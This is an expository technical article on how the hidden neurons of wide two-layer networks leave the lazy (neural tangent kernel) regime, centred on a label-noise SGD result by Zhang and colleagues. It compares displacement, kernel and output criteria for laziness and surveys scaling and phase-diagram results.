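# How the hidden neurons of wide two-layer networks leave the lazy regime under SGD

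## Two-layer networks, stochastic gradient descent and the tangent kernel

Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples. A very wide network has so many weights that it can fit the examples with only a slight change to each one. This is called lazy training, and it leaves the network's hidden neurons almost the same as they were at their random starting values. In the rich regime, the neurons change enough to alter which properties of the input the network responds to. Wide networks with ordinary starting weights tend to begin in the lazy regime, and much theory concerns how they leave it. One possible cause is the randomness of the training algorithm. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a small model of this in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*. Their theorem states that if every training step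 adds fresh noise to the label, all the hidden neurons leave the lazy regime within an explicit number of steps.

### The network and its starting weights

The input is a vector x with d entries. Between input and output sits one layer of m hidden neurons, and m is the width of the network. Hidden neuron i has a vector of input weights w_i, with d entries, and a single output weight a_i. It computes the inner product w_i·x, applies a fixed function φ (the activation function) to the result, and multiplies by a_i. The network's output is the sum over neurons:

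f(x) = a_1 φ(w_1·x) + … + a_m φ(w_m·x)

The name "two-layer" counts the layers of weights. In a ReLU network, φ(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron responds to only half of all possible inputs. In a linear network φ(z) is simply z. If the vectors w_i form the rows of a matrix W and the output weights form a vector a, the linear network is

f(x) = aᵀWx

The network can represent only linear functions of x. A single vector θ = Wᵀa would give the same outputs, and training θ directly would be ordinary linear regression. But SGD adjusts W and a separately, and the output contains products of the two, so the network is nonlinear in its weights. This makes it about the simplest network in which to study whether hidden neurons move. Results about it do not automatically carry over to ReLU networks.

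Training starts from random weights, with each entry of w_i drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each a_i from one with mean 0 and variance 1/m. The squared norm of w_i is a sum of d terms with mean 1/d, so every neuron starts with a weight norm near 1, and the norms vary less when d is large. An output weight typically has size near 1/√m, and the squared norm of the whole vector a is close to 1. For inputs whose entries have size around 1, the starting output is also of order 1, because it is a sum of m terms of size about 1/√m whose random signs make them mostly cancel.

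### Stochastic gradient descent, with and without label noise

The training set holds n examples, each an input x with a label y. On one example the squared loss is ½(f(x) − y)². Its derivative with respect to the output is f(x) − y, the residual, for which r is the usual letter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in the version relevant here, picks one example at random at each step and moves every weight a short way downhill on that example's loss. The step size η sets how short. For the linear network the rules are

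w_i ← w_i − η r a_i x

a_i ← a_i − η r (w_i·x)

with the old values on the right-hand side of both. The two layers drive each other: a neuron's input weights move in proportion to its output weight, and the output weight moves in proportion to the neuron's response. And both moves are proportional to r. Once the network fits every training label exactly, a state known as interpolation, r is zero on whichever example comes up, and plain SGD stops dead. Zhang and colleagues assume that some θ does fit all the true labels, so such states exist in their setting.

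Label noise SGD changes one thing. Each step runs as follows:

1. Pick one training example (x, y) at random.
2. Toss a fair coin for the noise ε, which is +σ or −σ.
3. Compute the residual against the noisy label, r = f(x) − y − ε.
4. Update all the weights with the two rules above, then throw ε away.

The last point matters. If the noise were drawn once and kept, a wide enough network could simply fit the corrupted labels and come to rest. With a fresh coin at each step there is nothing stable to fit. At a point of interpolation for the true labels the residual is −ε, of size σ, so the weights keep getting kicked for as long as training runs. The kicks average to zero over the coin, and it is not obvious that they should lead anywhere. (That they do is the subject of later sections.)

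For classification, the analogue is to replace the label, with small probability τ, by a random wrong one. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, by around 1.5% on the CIFAR-10 image set for τ between 0.05 and 0.2. Their theory covers the regression version with ±σ.

### Linearisation and the tangent kernel

Suppose the weights have moved from their starting values W₀ and a₀ by amounts ΔW and Δa. Multiplying out the linear network gives

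f(x) = a₀ᵀW₀x + ΔaᵀW₀x + a₀ᵀΔWx + ΔaᵀΔWx

The first term is the network's output at the start of training. The next two are linear in the weight changes, and the fourth contains a product of changes. Linearisation drops the fourth term. If all the changes are small, their product is smaller still, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. Definitions of laziness differ on how small the changes must be and how to measure them. For other activation functions, linearisation is also a first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, but the discarded part is more complicated.

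The tangent kernel comes from asking what one training step does to the output at some other input. Write K(x, x′) for the inner product of two gradients, that of f(x) and that of f(x′), each taken over all the weights. A step on the example x′ with residual r shifts the weights by −ηr times the gradient of f(x′). To first order the output at x therefore changes by

−η r K(x, x′)

The kernel measures how much correcting the network's output at x′ also changes its output at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that, for networks of any depth with smooth activation functions, the kernel in the infinite-width limit does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training.

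For the linear network the calculation takes two lines. The derivative of f(x) with respect to a_i is w_i·x. The derivative with respect to the vector w_i is a_i x. Multiplying the matching derivatives at x and x′ and summing over neurons gives (w_i·x)(w_i·x′) from the output weights and a_i² x·x′ from the input weights, which add up to

K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ + ||a||² x·x′

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives a matrix version for networks with several outputs, which reduces to this one when there is a single output. For a general activation function φ, neuron i contributes φ(z)φ(z′) + a_i² φ′(z)φ′(z′) x·x′, where z and z′ are the inner products of its weight vector with the inputs x and x′. With ReLU, this contribution is zero unless the neuron is active on both inputs.

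With the starting weights above and m much larger than d, WᵀW is close to m/d times the identity and ||a||² is close to 1, so the formula's first term is about m/d times the second. The output weights therefore account for nearly all of the initial learning, and the input weights, whose movement defines escape from the lazy regime, contribute very little.

Zhang and colleagues call their starting weights "NTK initialization", after the neural tangent kernel, but their convention differs from that of Jacot and colleagues, who start all weights with variance 1 and put explicit factors of 1/√width inside the network function. The two conventions can represent the same functions, but their gradients differ in size, so they need different step sizes. Under the standard convention, with variances of 1/d and 1/m and no extra factor, K(x, x) is roughly m + d for an input of squared norm d, and the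 step size must shrink in proportion to 1/m. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that linearisation also holds under this convention with such a step size.

### A toy case with four neurons

The smallest useful example has one training input, the number 1, with label 0. The residual is then just the output f, and the kernel is a single number, K = ||w||² + ||a||², where w lists the neurons' input weights. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, derived exact update equations for this case. Without the 1/√width factor that their network carries, they read

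f_new = (1 − ηK + η²f²) f

K_new = K − ηf²(4 − ηK)

These two equations are coupled and nonlinear. If K barely changes and η²f² is negligible, we can ignore the second equation, and the first becomes f_new = (1 − ηK) f, where 1 − ηK is constant. After t steps the output is (1 − ηK)ᵗ times its starting value, so training converges whenever η is below 2/K.

For example, a network with d = 1 and m = 4 might have input weights 1, −1, 1 and 1 and output weights all equal to ½, which are typical starting sizes. The output is then 1 and the kernel is 5. With η = 0.1, the output would halve at every step under the fixed-kernel rule.

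| Step | Actual output | Output if the kernel stayed at 5 | Actual kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 0.250 | 4.56 |
| 3 | 0.149 | 0.125 | 4.53 |

By the end of training, the kernel has settled near 4.52, just under a tenth below its initial value. Even with four neurons, the linear prediction is fairly accurate.

With 400 neurons the prediction is nearly perfect. The input weights are again ±1, with 210 positive and 190 negative, and the output weights are 1/20, so the output is again 1. The kernel is 401, and a step size of 0.5/401 gives the same predicted halving. Over all of training the kernel drops by about 0.006. Each input weight moves by 0.00006 in the first step, compared with 0.05 in the four-neuron network. The output still goes to zero as predicted, because 400 tiny changes all push it in the same direction.

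Lee and colleagues describe the general pattern of the lazy regime, in which individual weights hardly move but "collectively conspire" to change the output by a finite amount. Similarly, St-Arnaud (2025) found experimentally in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that as networks get wider, the change in each hidden neuron's activation vanishes, but the norm of all the changes taken together does not.

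With n examples, the residual becomes a list of n residuals and K becomes an n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs. If the table is constant, a gradient step on the summed loss multiplies the list by the fixed matrix I − ηK. In the limit of very small steps, this becomes the differential equation dr/dt = −Kr. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) averages the loss over examples, so the right-hand side there is −Kr/n. In both conventions, the residual splits along the eigenvectors of K into components that each shrink at their own constant rate. One-example SGD applies a different matrix at each step, depending on which example is drawn, but all of these matrices can be computed in advance from K. Label noise adds random perturbations to this linear system.

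Proofs of lazy training require far greater widths than it needs in practice, at least on small data sets. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a complete proof, checked by computer in the language Lean, that wide two-layer networks train lazily. The proof requires a smooth and bounded activation function such as tanh, which excludes both ReLU and the linear network, and for 16 training examples it requires a width of at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵. In contrast, Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 images, and its outputs and individual weights closely tracked the linearised prediction.

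### Why a fixed kernel is a limitation

If K never changes, every training step adds a multiple of K(x, x′) to the network's output, for some training input x′. The final function is therefore the initial one plus a weighted sum of n functions that are fixed before training. The labels determine only the weights in that sum, and in this sense a network with a fixed kernel cannot learn features. In the wide linear network, the initial kernel is close to a multiple of x·x′, so it weights all input directions equally, including the many that may be irrelevant to the label.

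Networks that stay in the lazy regime can need much more training data. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares lazy and rich networks on judging whether two symbols are the same or different. The rich networks reached the best possible test accuracy after enough training symbols, while the lazy ones relied on statistical associations that took far more data to learn. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, give a more precise result for a simpler model, a linear predictor in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. When only κ of the d coefficients are nonzero, gradient descent that starts in the lazy regime needs a number of examples at least proportional to d, while label noise SGD succeeds with on the order of κ ln d examples, however large the starting weights.

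## What counts as leaving the lazy regime

In lazy training, each hidden neuron stays near its starting weights, the tangent kernel stays nearly fixed, and the network's outputs follow those of its linearised model. Researchers define the regime by different properties among these, so a network can have left it under one definition but not another. This matters for the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because a very wide network can leave the regime by their definition while its kernel hardly changes.

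### Four criteria

The definition in Zhang and colleagues concerns only the input weights. A network is lazy at step t if

||w_i(t) − w_i(0)|| ≤ 1/√m for every hidden neuron i.

With 10,000 hidden neurons the limit is 0.01, about a hundredth of a neuron's starting norm. The output weights may move any distance.

In *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime*, Nichani, Bai and Lee use the same scale but require more movement. They study two-layer networks with a smooth activation function and fixed output weights. Such a network can fit the training data with each neuron moving only about 1/√m from its initial weights. To escape, each neuron must move much farther, meaning that the ratio of its displacement to 1/√m must grow without limit as the networks get larger. If every neuron moves 2/√m at every width, the networks have left the lazy regime by the first definition but not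 by this one.

A Taylor expansion shows roughly how far neurons must move to leave the lazy regime. In the network of Nichani and colleagues, the second-order term contains the square of each neuron's movement, summed over neurons and divided by √m. If every neuron moves a distance s, the term can reach about √m·s²/2. For m = 10,000 neurons and s = 1/√m, that is 0.005, which is negligible. The term reaches order 1 only when s is around m^(−1/4), or 0.1 in the same network. At such distances the linearisation no longer tracks training, although the second-order expansion still can.

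Under a third criterion, the network has left the lazy regime when its tangent kernel has changed by a fraction, say 10%, that does not shrink as the width grows. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives a closely related condition, under which training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights barely changes. The kernel is a product of two such derivatives, so a 1% change in the derivative changes the kernel by at most about 2%.

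By the fourth criterion, a network has left the lazy regime if its outputs separate from those of its linearised model when both start from the same weights and train on the same data. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy if the two optimisation paths remain close until training stops, while Bartlett and colleagues require closeness at all times. The stopping time matters because any smooth network follows its linearisation for the first few steps. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove a bound on the output gap that grows with the square of the number of steps. A network could therefore be lazy when it first fits its data and no longer lazy after a million further steps with label noise.

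If both models end up fitting every training label, their final outputs on the training set agree even if they trained differently, so comparing them is informative only on new inputs or during training. Agreement on new inputs can also be harder to guarantee than a good fit. For a two-layer network with a smooth activation function and fixed output weights, Bartlett and colleagues prove that training loss converges quickly to zero once the width m is well above n²/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. Their bound on the output gap at new inputs becomes small only when m is also well above n⁵/d⁴, though they do not expect this condition to be tight. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions give widths of 10,000 for the first condition and 10 million for the second.

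### Displacement bounds in the early convergence proofs

The scale 1/√m comes from proofs that wide networks can fit their training data. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, treat a two-layer ReLU network whose output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. The inputs have norm 1, and each input weight starts from a normal distribution with variance 1. Their argument bounds the movement of every single neuron. For training in infinitely small steps it runs as follows:

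1. Let λ₀ be the least eigenvalue of the n-by-n kernel table in the limit of infinite width. It is positive if no two training inputs are parallel.
2. As long as the least eigenvalue of the actual kernel stays above λ₀/2, the norm of the list of n residuals shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t/2).
3. The speed of any neuron is at most √(n/m) times that norm.
4. Adding up the movement over all time gives a displacement of at most 2√n·||r(0)||/(λ₀√m), where r(0) is the list of starting residuals.

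(Du and colleagues print the bound without the factor 2, because they lose a square root between the second and third steps. The scaling is the same. For ordinary gradient descent their constant is 4.)

With labels of ordinary size, ||r(0)|| is around √n, so the bound is proportional to n/(λ₀√m), where n is the number of examples and λ₀ is the least eigenvalue of the limiting kernel. In this network, every diagonal entry of that kernel is ½, so λ₀ is at most ½. For 1,000 examples, the bound is therefore thousands of times larger than 1/√m.

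Training is still lazy if the network is wide enough. With ReLU and fixed output weights, the neurons affect the kernel only through which inputs activate them. A neuron that moves a distance R can switch on or off for a given input only if its starting inner product with that input had absolute value less than R. The probability of this is at most 0.8R, so the expected change in any kernel entry is at most 1.6R. Du and colleagues use this to show that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 if every neuron stays within a small multiple of λ₀/n² of its start.

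The safe radius does not depend on the width, whereas the displacement bound shrinks like 1/√m. For a fixed probability of failure, the bound drops below the radius once m exceeds a multiple of n⁶/λ₀⁴. Above that width, the proof guarantees that the kernel stays nearly fixed, with a total change of order 1/√m. In experiments with 1,000 random examples, Du and colleagues also saw the largest displacement of any neuron fall as they widened the network.

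In this network some neurons must move more than 1/√m, so the crossing is not just an artifact of a loose bound. Each output is a sum of m terms with weights ±1/√m, so if no neuron moves more than s, no output changes by more than √m·s. If every neuron stays within 1/√m, then no output can change by more than 1. If a label lies 5 away from the starting output, at least one neuron must move 5/√m or more to fit it, at every width. Such a network leaves the lazy regime, as Zhang and colleagues define it, simply by fitting its data, even though its kernel change goes to zero as the width grows.

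Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, prove a similar result for deep ReLU networks and for SGD. They bound the spectral norm of the change in each hidden weight matrix by a polynomial in n and 1/δ, divided by √m. Here δ is the smallest distance between two training inputs, and it has the same role as the least eigenvalue in Du and colleagues' result. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. No row of a matrix can be longer than the matrix's spectral norm, so the same bound holds for the change in each neuron's weights. They leave the polynomial unspecified and acknowledge that it is large.

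Zhang and colleagues claim that SGD from their starting weights stays in the lazy regime, and they cite Allen-Zhu and colleagues for this. The cited work cannot establish the claim under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its bound is a large polynomial divided by √m, which is much weaker than the required 1/√m. Its main proof also keeps the first and last layers fixed and initializes the output weights at a different scale.

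The same paper shows how the kernel criterion and the output criterion can give different results. If a weight change has spectral norm ω, then, ignoring depth and logarithms, the relative change in the kernel is at most about ω^(1/3), which is small whenever ω is small. The error in the linearised output is at most about √m·ω^(4/3), which is small only if ω is well below m^(−3/8). The bounds differ because a weight change of size ω can move the output by as much as √m·ω, so an error that is small relative to that movement can still be large in absolute terms. These are upper bounds, so the linearised output may still be accurate for larger ω, but the bounds do not guarantee it.

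A direct calculation for the linear network with the starting weights of Zhang and colleagues gives a much smaller displacement. One step without label noise moves w_i by −ηr·a_i·x and the overall linear map θ = Wᵀa by about −ηr·(m/d)·x, because WᵀW is close to m/d times the identity. Neuron i therefore moves by a_i·d/m times the change in θ. The map starts with norm near 1 and must reach a target that the theorem assumes is small, so θ changes by about 1 in total. Since a_i is typically about 1/√m in size, a typical neuron moves about d/m^(3/2). For 100 input dimensions and 10,000 neurons, this is 0.0001, a hundredth of the threshold.

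### Three test cases with 10,000 neurons

This linear network, with m = 10,000, d = 100 and its output weights left unchanged, shows how the criteria relate. A typical input has squared norm 100, so the kernel K(x, x) is about 10,100. The sum of the squared inner products (w_i·x)² contributes 10,000, and the output weights contribute 100. The threshold is 0.01.

If every neuron shrinks by 0.01 without turning, each inner product w_i·x falls by about 1%, so the sum of squares and the kernel both fall by about 2%.

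If every neuron instead moves 0.01 in its own random direction, each inner product changes by about 0.01, with a random sign. The increases and decreases mostly cancel in the sum of squares, leaving a net change of about 2 out of 10,000.

Finally, if a single neuron moves a distance of 1, a hundred times the threshold, while the other 9,999 don't move, only one term in the sum changes, again typically by a few units out of 10,000. The effect can be larger for an input that points exactly along that neuron, but even doubling the neuron's length would raise the kernel there by only about 3%.

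| Change to the input weights | Largest displacement | Total displacement of W | Kernel change at a typical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron shrinks by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | −2% |
| Every neuron moves 0.01 in a random direction | 0.01 | 1 | about 0.02% |
| One neuron moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0.02% |

The total displacement, the square root of the sum of all the squared displacements, is the same in all three cases. *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (Li, Luo and Zhou, 2024) measures laziness by the relative distance that each layer's weights travel. The starting norm of W is about 100, so every case is a 1% change by that measure. Under the per-neuron definition, the first two cases are exactly at the limit and the third is far outside it, even though the third changes the kernel at a typical input only a hundredth as much as the first.

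In every case, the outputs at a typical input change by only about 0.01, compared with a starting output of order 1. Even if the kernel were 2% smaller from the first step on, the residual would lag behind its predicted value by at most about 0.7% of its initial value. Uniform shrinking multiplies the kernel by nearly the same factor for all inputs, so it slows training slightly without changing the function that training converges to. In the ReLU network of Du and colleagues, shrinking would not change the kernel at all, because shortening a neuron's weight vector doesn't change which inputs activate it.

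The same displacement changes the kernel more when every neuron moves 0.01 along one shared input direction, each towards the side it is already on. The kernel then rises by about 17% for an input in that direction, but changes by less than 0.2% for a typical input. It begins to favour one direction, which feature learning requires. This effect shrinks in proportion to √(d/m), so in a network much wider than its input dimension, keeping every neuron within 1/√m of its starting point guarantees a nearly fixed kernel. The kernel can also stay nearly fixed when a neuron moves farther, as the single-neuron example shows.

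### What crossing the threshold shows

In the linear network of Zhang and colleagues, a neuron that moves more than 1/√m has gone much farther than fitting the data requires. Crossing this threshold is therefore good evidence that something else, such as label noise, is moving the neuron, but poor evidence that the kernel has changed much or that the network has learned features. Halving the kernel by shrinking every neuron equally would require each to lose about 29% of its norm. That is 29 times the threshold distance with 10,000 neurons and 290 times with a million, so a crossing is weaker evidence of kernel change in wider networks.

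The definition of Zhang and colleagues requires *every* neuron to stay within 1/√m, so the network stops being lazy as soon as *one* neuron leaves. The table's last row shows how little one departure may matter. The escape theorem makes the much stronger claim that all the neurons leave. Its proof by contradiction correctly starts by supposing that at least one neuron stays within the threshold for the whole period. A contradiction would show that each neuron first leaves within the stated number of steps, though the neurons need not leave together and may come back. However, the supporting lemmas assume that the network is still lazy, which by the definition is no longer true once the first neuron has left.

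In their experiments on real images, Zhang and colleagues switch to the output criterion. They trained a WideResNet, a deep image-recognition network, on 64 images by gradient descent, with and without label noise, and compared its loss curves with those of a linearised model. The curves stayed close without label noise, but with it they diverged and the norm of the WideResNet's first-layer weights fell noticeably. However, the linearised model was trained without label noise, which would have altered its loss curve too, so some of the divergence may come directly from the noisy labels rather than from a change of regime. A linearised model trained with the same noise would have been a better control.

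## How width and initial scale decide whether training is lazy

How far the hidden neurons move during training depends largely on the network's width, the size of the initial random weights in each layer, and any constant that multiplies the output. At some initial scales, training is not lazy no matter how wide the network is.

### A criterion for lazy training

Chizat and colleagues combine these choices into one number. Let h be the function that takes the weights to the network's outputs on the training set, w₀ the starting weights and y* the labels. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

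κ = ||h(w₀) − y*|| · ||D²h(w₀)|| / ||Dh(w₀)||²

is much smaller than 1. The factors are:

- ||h(w₀) − y*||, the distance between the starting outputs and the labels;
- ||Dh(w₀)||, the size of the first derivative, which is the most that the outputs can move per unit of movement in the weights (its square is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel table);
- ||D²h(w₀)||, the size of the second derivative, which measures how fast the first derivative changes as the weights move.

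With a single training example, the linearised model fits the label once its weights have moved a distance of |r|/||Dh||, where r is the starting residual. Over that distance, the derivative changes by up to ||D²h|| · |r|/||Dh||. Dividing this by ||Dh|| gives the relative change, which is κ. When κ is small, the network can fit the label before its derivative, and therefore its kernel, has changed much.

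For the linear network on one input x, the second derivative has size ||x|| and the squared first derivative is K(x, x), so κ = |r|·||x||/K(x, x). In the toy case with input 1, κ is 0.2 for the four-neuron network and 0.0025 for the 400-neuron network. A network with 10,000 neurons, 100 input dimensions and the standard starting weights has a κ of about 0.001 when the residual is 1.

The criterion also explains why multiplying the output by a large constant α makes any smooth model lazy, not only neural networks. If the output starts at zero, the weights need to move only 1/α as far to reach the same labels. The linear part of the change in output then scales as α × 1/α, so it stays the same, while the quadratic part scales as α × 1/α² = 1/α. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order 1/α and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the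 linearised model's. They also divide the loss by α², because the kernel grows by that factor and would otherwise speed up training by the same amount.

This works only if the starting output is near zero. Otherwise, α also multiplies the starting output, so the residual grows in proportion to α and κ levels off instead of falling. The usual remedies are to subtract the starting output or to pair each neuron with another that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight.

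Larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger α. In a two-layer ReLU or linear network, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues trained wide ReLU networks on labels generated by a network of three neurons. The trained neurons turned towards the directions of those three when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved when the starting weights were large, although the network still fitted the data. With 100-dimensional inputs, the test error rose with the starting scale until it matched that of the linearised model.

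### Scaling the output by 1/√m or by 1/m

Suppose every weight starts with a size of order 1, whatever the width, and the output is

f(x) = α (a_1 φ(w_1·x) + … + a_m φ(w_m·x))

α determines how far the neurons must move. If each of the m neurons moves a distance s in the direction that helps most, the output changes by roughly mαs. With α = 1/√m, as in the network of Du and colleagues, each neuron needs to move only about 1/√m to change the output by 1. With α = 1/m, the output changes by roughly s, so each neuron must move a distance of about 1, comparable to its starting size, however many neurons there are.

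Chizat and colleagues show that for smooth two-layer models whose neurons have zero expected output at initialization, the expected κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mα). This bound goes to zero as the width grows if α = 1/√m, but stays near 1 if α = 1/m, so it does not guarantee lazy training in that case. Scaling by 1/m is called mean-field scaling because a differential equation for the distribution of the neurons' weights describes training in the infinite-width limit. Infinitely wide networks can therefore be rich under this scaling.

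Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, explored the range between the two scalings. They started from networks with the 1/√m factor, subtracted the initial output and multiplied the difference by a constant g. Setting g = 1 gives the usual lazy scaling, and g = 1/√m gives the mean-field one. In their main experiments, they trained networks with three hidden layers to sort 10,000 clothing images into two classes, at different widths and with g ranging over 11 orders of magnitude.

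The outcome depended mainly on the product g√m. After rescaling, the test-error curves for different widths coincided when plotted against this product, as did the curves for the change in the kernel. The crossover between lazy and rich training came at a g proportional to 1/√m, where the kernel changed by about its initial size. Well into the lazy regime, the relative change in the kernel fell in proportion to 1/(g√m). Once g√m reached about 1,000, the test error matched that of a network with a frozen kernel.

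Geiger and colleagues explain the crossover by comparing two times. In their units of time, a lazy network fits its data in a time of order 1, whereas the output weights and the signals inside the network take about g√m to change substantially. If g√m is large, training ends before they change substantially. If g√m is small, they change substantially while the output is still far from the labels, and the rest of training is nonlinear. Widening a network at fixed g therefore makes it lazier.

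Fully connected networks usually had lower test error in the lazy regime than in the rich regime, including on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. But a convolutional network, a type designed for images, did better on CIFAR-10 in the rich regime.

### The phase diagram of two-layer networks

A single output factor does not capture the difference between the layers' starting sizes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, treat the two separately. Let s_a and s_w be the standard deviations of the starting output weights and of the entries of the input weights, and let α again multiply the output. Two exponents describe how these depend on the width:

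- γ, defined by α·s_a·s_w ≈ m^(−γ), measures how quickly one neuron's contribution to the output shrinks;
- γ′, defined by s_a/s_w ≈ m^(−γ′), measures how quickly the output weights shrink relative to the input weights.

The exact definitions are limits of ratios of logarithms as m goes to infinity. Very wide networks with the same two exponents behave alike, except that they may train at different speeds.

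A rough calculation gives the boundary between the regimes. Suppose the labels have size 1. If the neurons stay close to their starting weights but their contributions add up, they can produce an output of about m·α·s_a·s_w, or m^(1−γ). For γ below 1, this output grows with the width, so a small relative change in each neuron is enough to fit the labels.

For γ above 1, the starting weights are too small to fit the labels, so some of them have to grow. If the output weights start much smaller than the input weights, they also learn much faster. They can grow to about the size of the input weights without changing the input weights much, and the network's output can then reach m^(1−γ+γ′). This is enough to fit the labels if γ′ is greater than γ − 1. If γ′ is smaller than γ − 1, the input weights have to grow too.

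Luo and colleagues divide the total displacement of the input weights by their total starting norm, and take the largest value of this ratio over training. The limit of that maximum as the width grows defines three regimes.

In the *linear* regime, where γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the limit is zero, and the neurons point in almost the same directions after training as before. If γ ≥ 1 in this regime, the output weights may change a great deal, but the network is linear in them, so it still trains much like a linear model.

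In the *condensed* regime, where γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, the relative displacement grows without limit, and the neurons that contribute most to the output gather around a few directions. In experiments with 1,000, 10,000 and a million neurons, these clusters became sharper as the width increased.

The *critical* regime, which includes mean-field scaling, is the boundary between the other two. The relative displacement there stays of order 1, and how strongly the neurons cluster hardly depends on the width.

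Luo and colleagues prove the limits on both sides of the boundary for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On the condensed side, they assume that training reaches a low loss. They also measure the boundary in networks of up to 40,000 neurons trained on four data points, and in wider networks trained on images of handwritten digits. In both cases it is close to the predicted lines.

| Starting weights | Output factor | s_a | s_w | γ | γ′ | Regime |
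|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1/√m | 1/√d | ½ | ½ | linear |
| Jacot and colleagues' convention | 1/√m | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | linear |
| Mean-field | 1/m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | critical |
| Xavier | 1 | √(2/(m+1)) | √(2/(m+d)) | 1 | 0 | critical |

For the standard starting weights, which Zhang and colleagues use, the product α·s_a·s_w is 1/√(md) and the ratio s_a/s_w is √(d/m). With d fixed, both shrink like m^(−½), so both exponents are ½, well inside the linear regime. The theorem's bound on the relative displacement there shrinks like (log m)/m, and the direct estimate for the linear network, d/m^(3/2), is smaller still. (For γ of ½ or less, the theorem requires a starting output of zero, so strictly it covers a version of the standard start with the random output removed.)

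Xavier weights, another common choice, fall on the boundary instead, because their input weights also shrink as the network widens. The exponents describe a limit, and real networks can differ noticeably from it. With 10,000 neurons and 100 input dimensions, the standard start has a product of 0.001 and a ratio of 0.1, which correspond to exponents of 0.75 and 0.25. These exponents are closer to the boundary than (½, ½) but still on the lazy side.

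Luo and colleagues' results are for ReLU networks, but the rough calculation also applies to linear ones. In both, a very wide network with the standard initialization, trained with infinitely small steps, never leaves the lazy regime. If its neurons do leave, the cause must be something the diagram omits, such as SGD's noise and finite step size.

### The relative scale of the two layers

The exponent γ′ matters because training with very small steps conserves the layer imbalance of each neuron i, ||w_i||² − a_i². In the linear network, one such step changes both terms by the same amount, −2η r a_i (w_i·x). A finite step leaves a remainder of order η², through which noise can slowly shrink the neuron. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) use this conservation law to work out how the relative scale of the layers affects learning, though they define the imbalance with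 the opposite sign.

They first solve a linear network with a single neuron, f(x) = a w·x, for inputs with the same variance in every direction. The network's kernel has a part proportional to a², which treats all input directions alike, and a part that depends on w.

If a² is much larger than ||w||², the constant part of the kernel dominates. The kernel then hardly changes as the input weights turn towards the target, so training is lazy.

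If the two are equal, both parts change substantially, and training is rich from the start.

If ||w||² is much larger than a², the output weight a adjusts first. It fits the data as well as it can without changing the direction of w, so training looks lazy. If w does not already point along the target, w then turns slowly, and the kernel changes late in training. The delay is proportional to the imbalance.

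The standard initialization is a strong case of this last kind. A typical neuron has ||w_i||² near 1 and a_i² near 1/m, so its imbalance is close to 1. With 10,000 neurons, the product 2|a_i|·||w_i|| is about 0.02, whereas in a balanced neuron it would equal the sum of the two squares. But a wide network does not undergo the late change that a single neuron does. When there are more neurons than input dimensions, their random directions already span the input space, so the output weights can combine them into any linear function without any neuron having to turn. Kunin and colleagues find that such linear networks are lazy when all the imbalances are large and have the same sign, and become rich as the imbalances go to zero.

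ReLU networks behave differently when the output weights start larger than the input weights. If a neuron's input weights start very small, even a short movement can turn them through a large angle, changing which inputs activate the neuron and therefore the kernel. Kunin and colleagues found the fastest feature learning in networks of this kind, with little total movement of the weights. A small displacement therefore indicates lazy training only if it is small relative to the initial length of the neuron's input weight vector. With the standard initialization, that length is about 1, so a displacement of 1/√m turns the vector very little.

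Whether training is lazy depends on the overall scale of the output as well as the imbalance. Kunin and colleagues point out that the 1/√m and 1/m scalings start with the same distribution of imbalances, yet training is lazy under 1/√m and rich under 1/m.

### Networks that are partly lazy

The regimes described so far apply to a whole network, but one part of a network can be lazy while another is rich. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024) show this for linear networks with several outputs in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix, whose singular values are the factors by which it stretches particular input directions. Tu et al. initialize the weights in both layers with the same variance v.

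For networks much wider than the numbers of inputs and outputs, Tu and colleagues show that the speed of learning along a singular value s is approximately proportional to

√(s² + (vm)²)

The product of variance and width, vm, acts as a threshold for each singular value s. The learning speed is nearly constant while s is well below vm, as in a linear model, but becomes proportional to s well above it, so large singular values grow faster than small ones. If vm is 1, learning is only 0.5% faster at s = 0.1 than at zero, but ten times faster at s = 10. In a wide network, all the singular values start below the threshold, and some may cross it during training.

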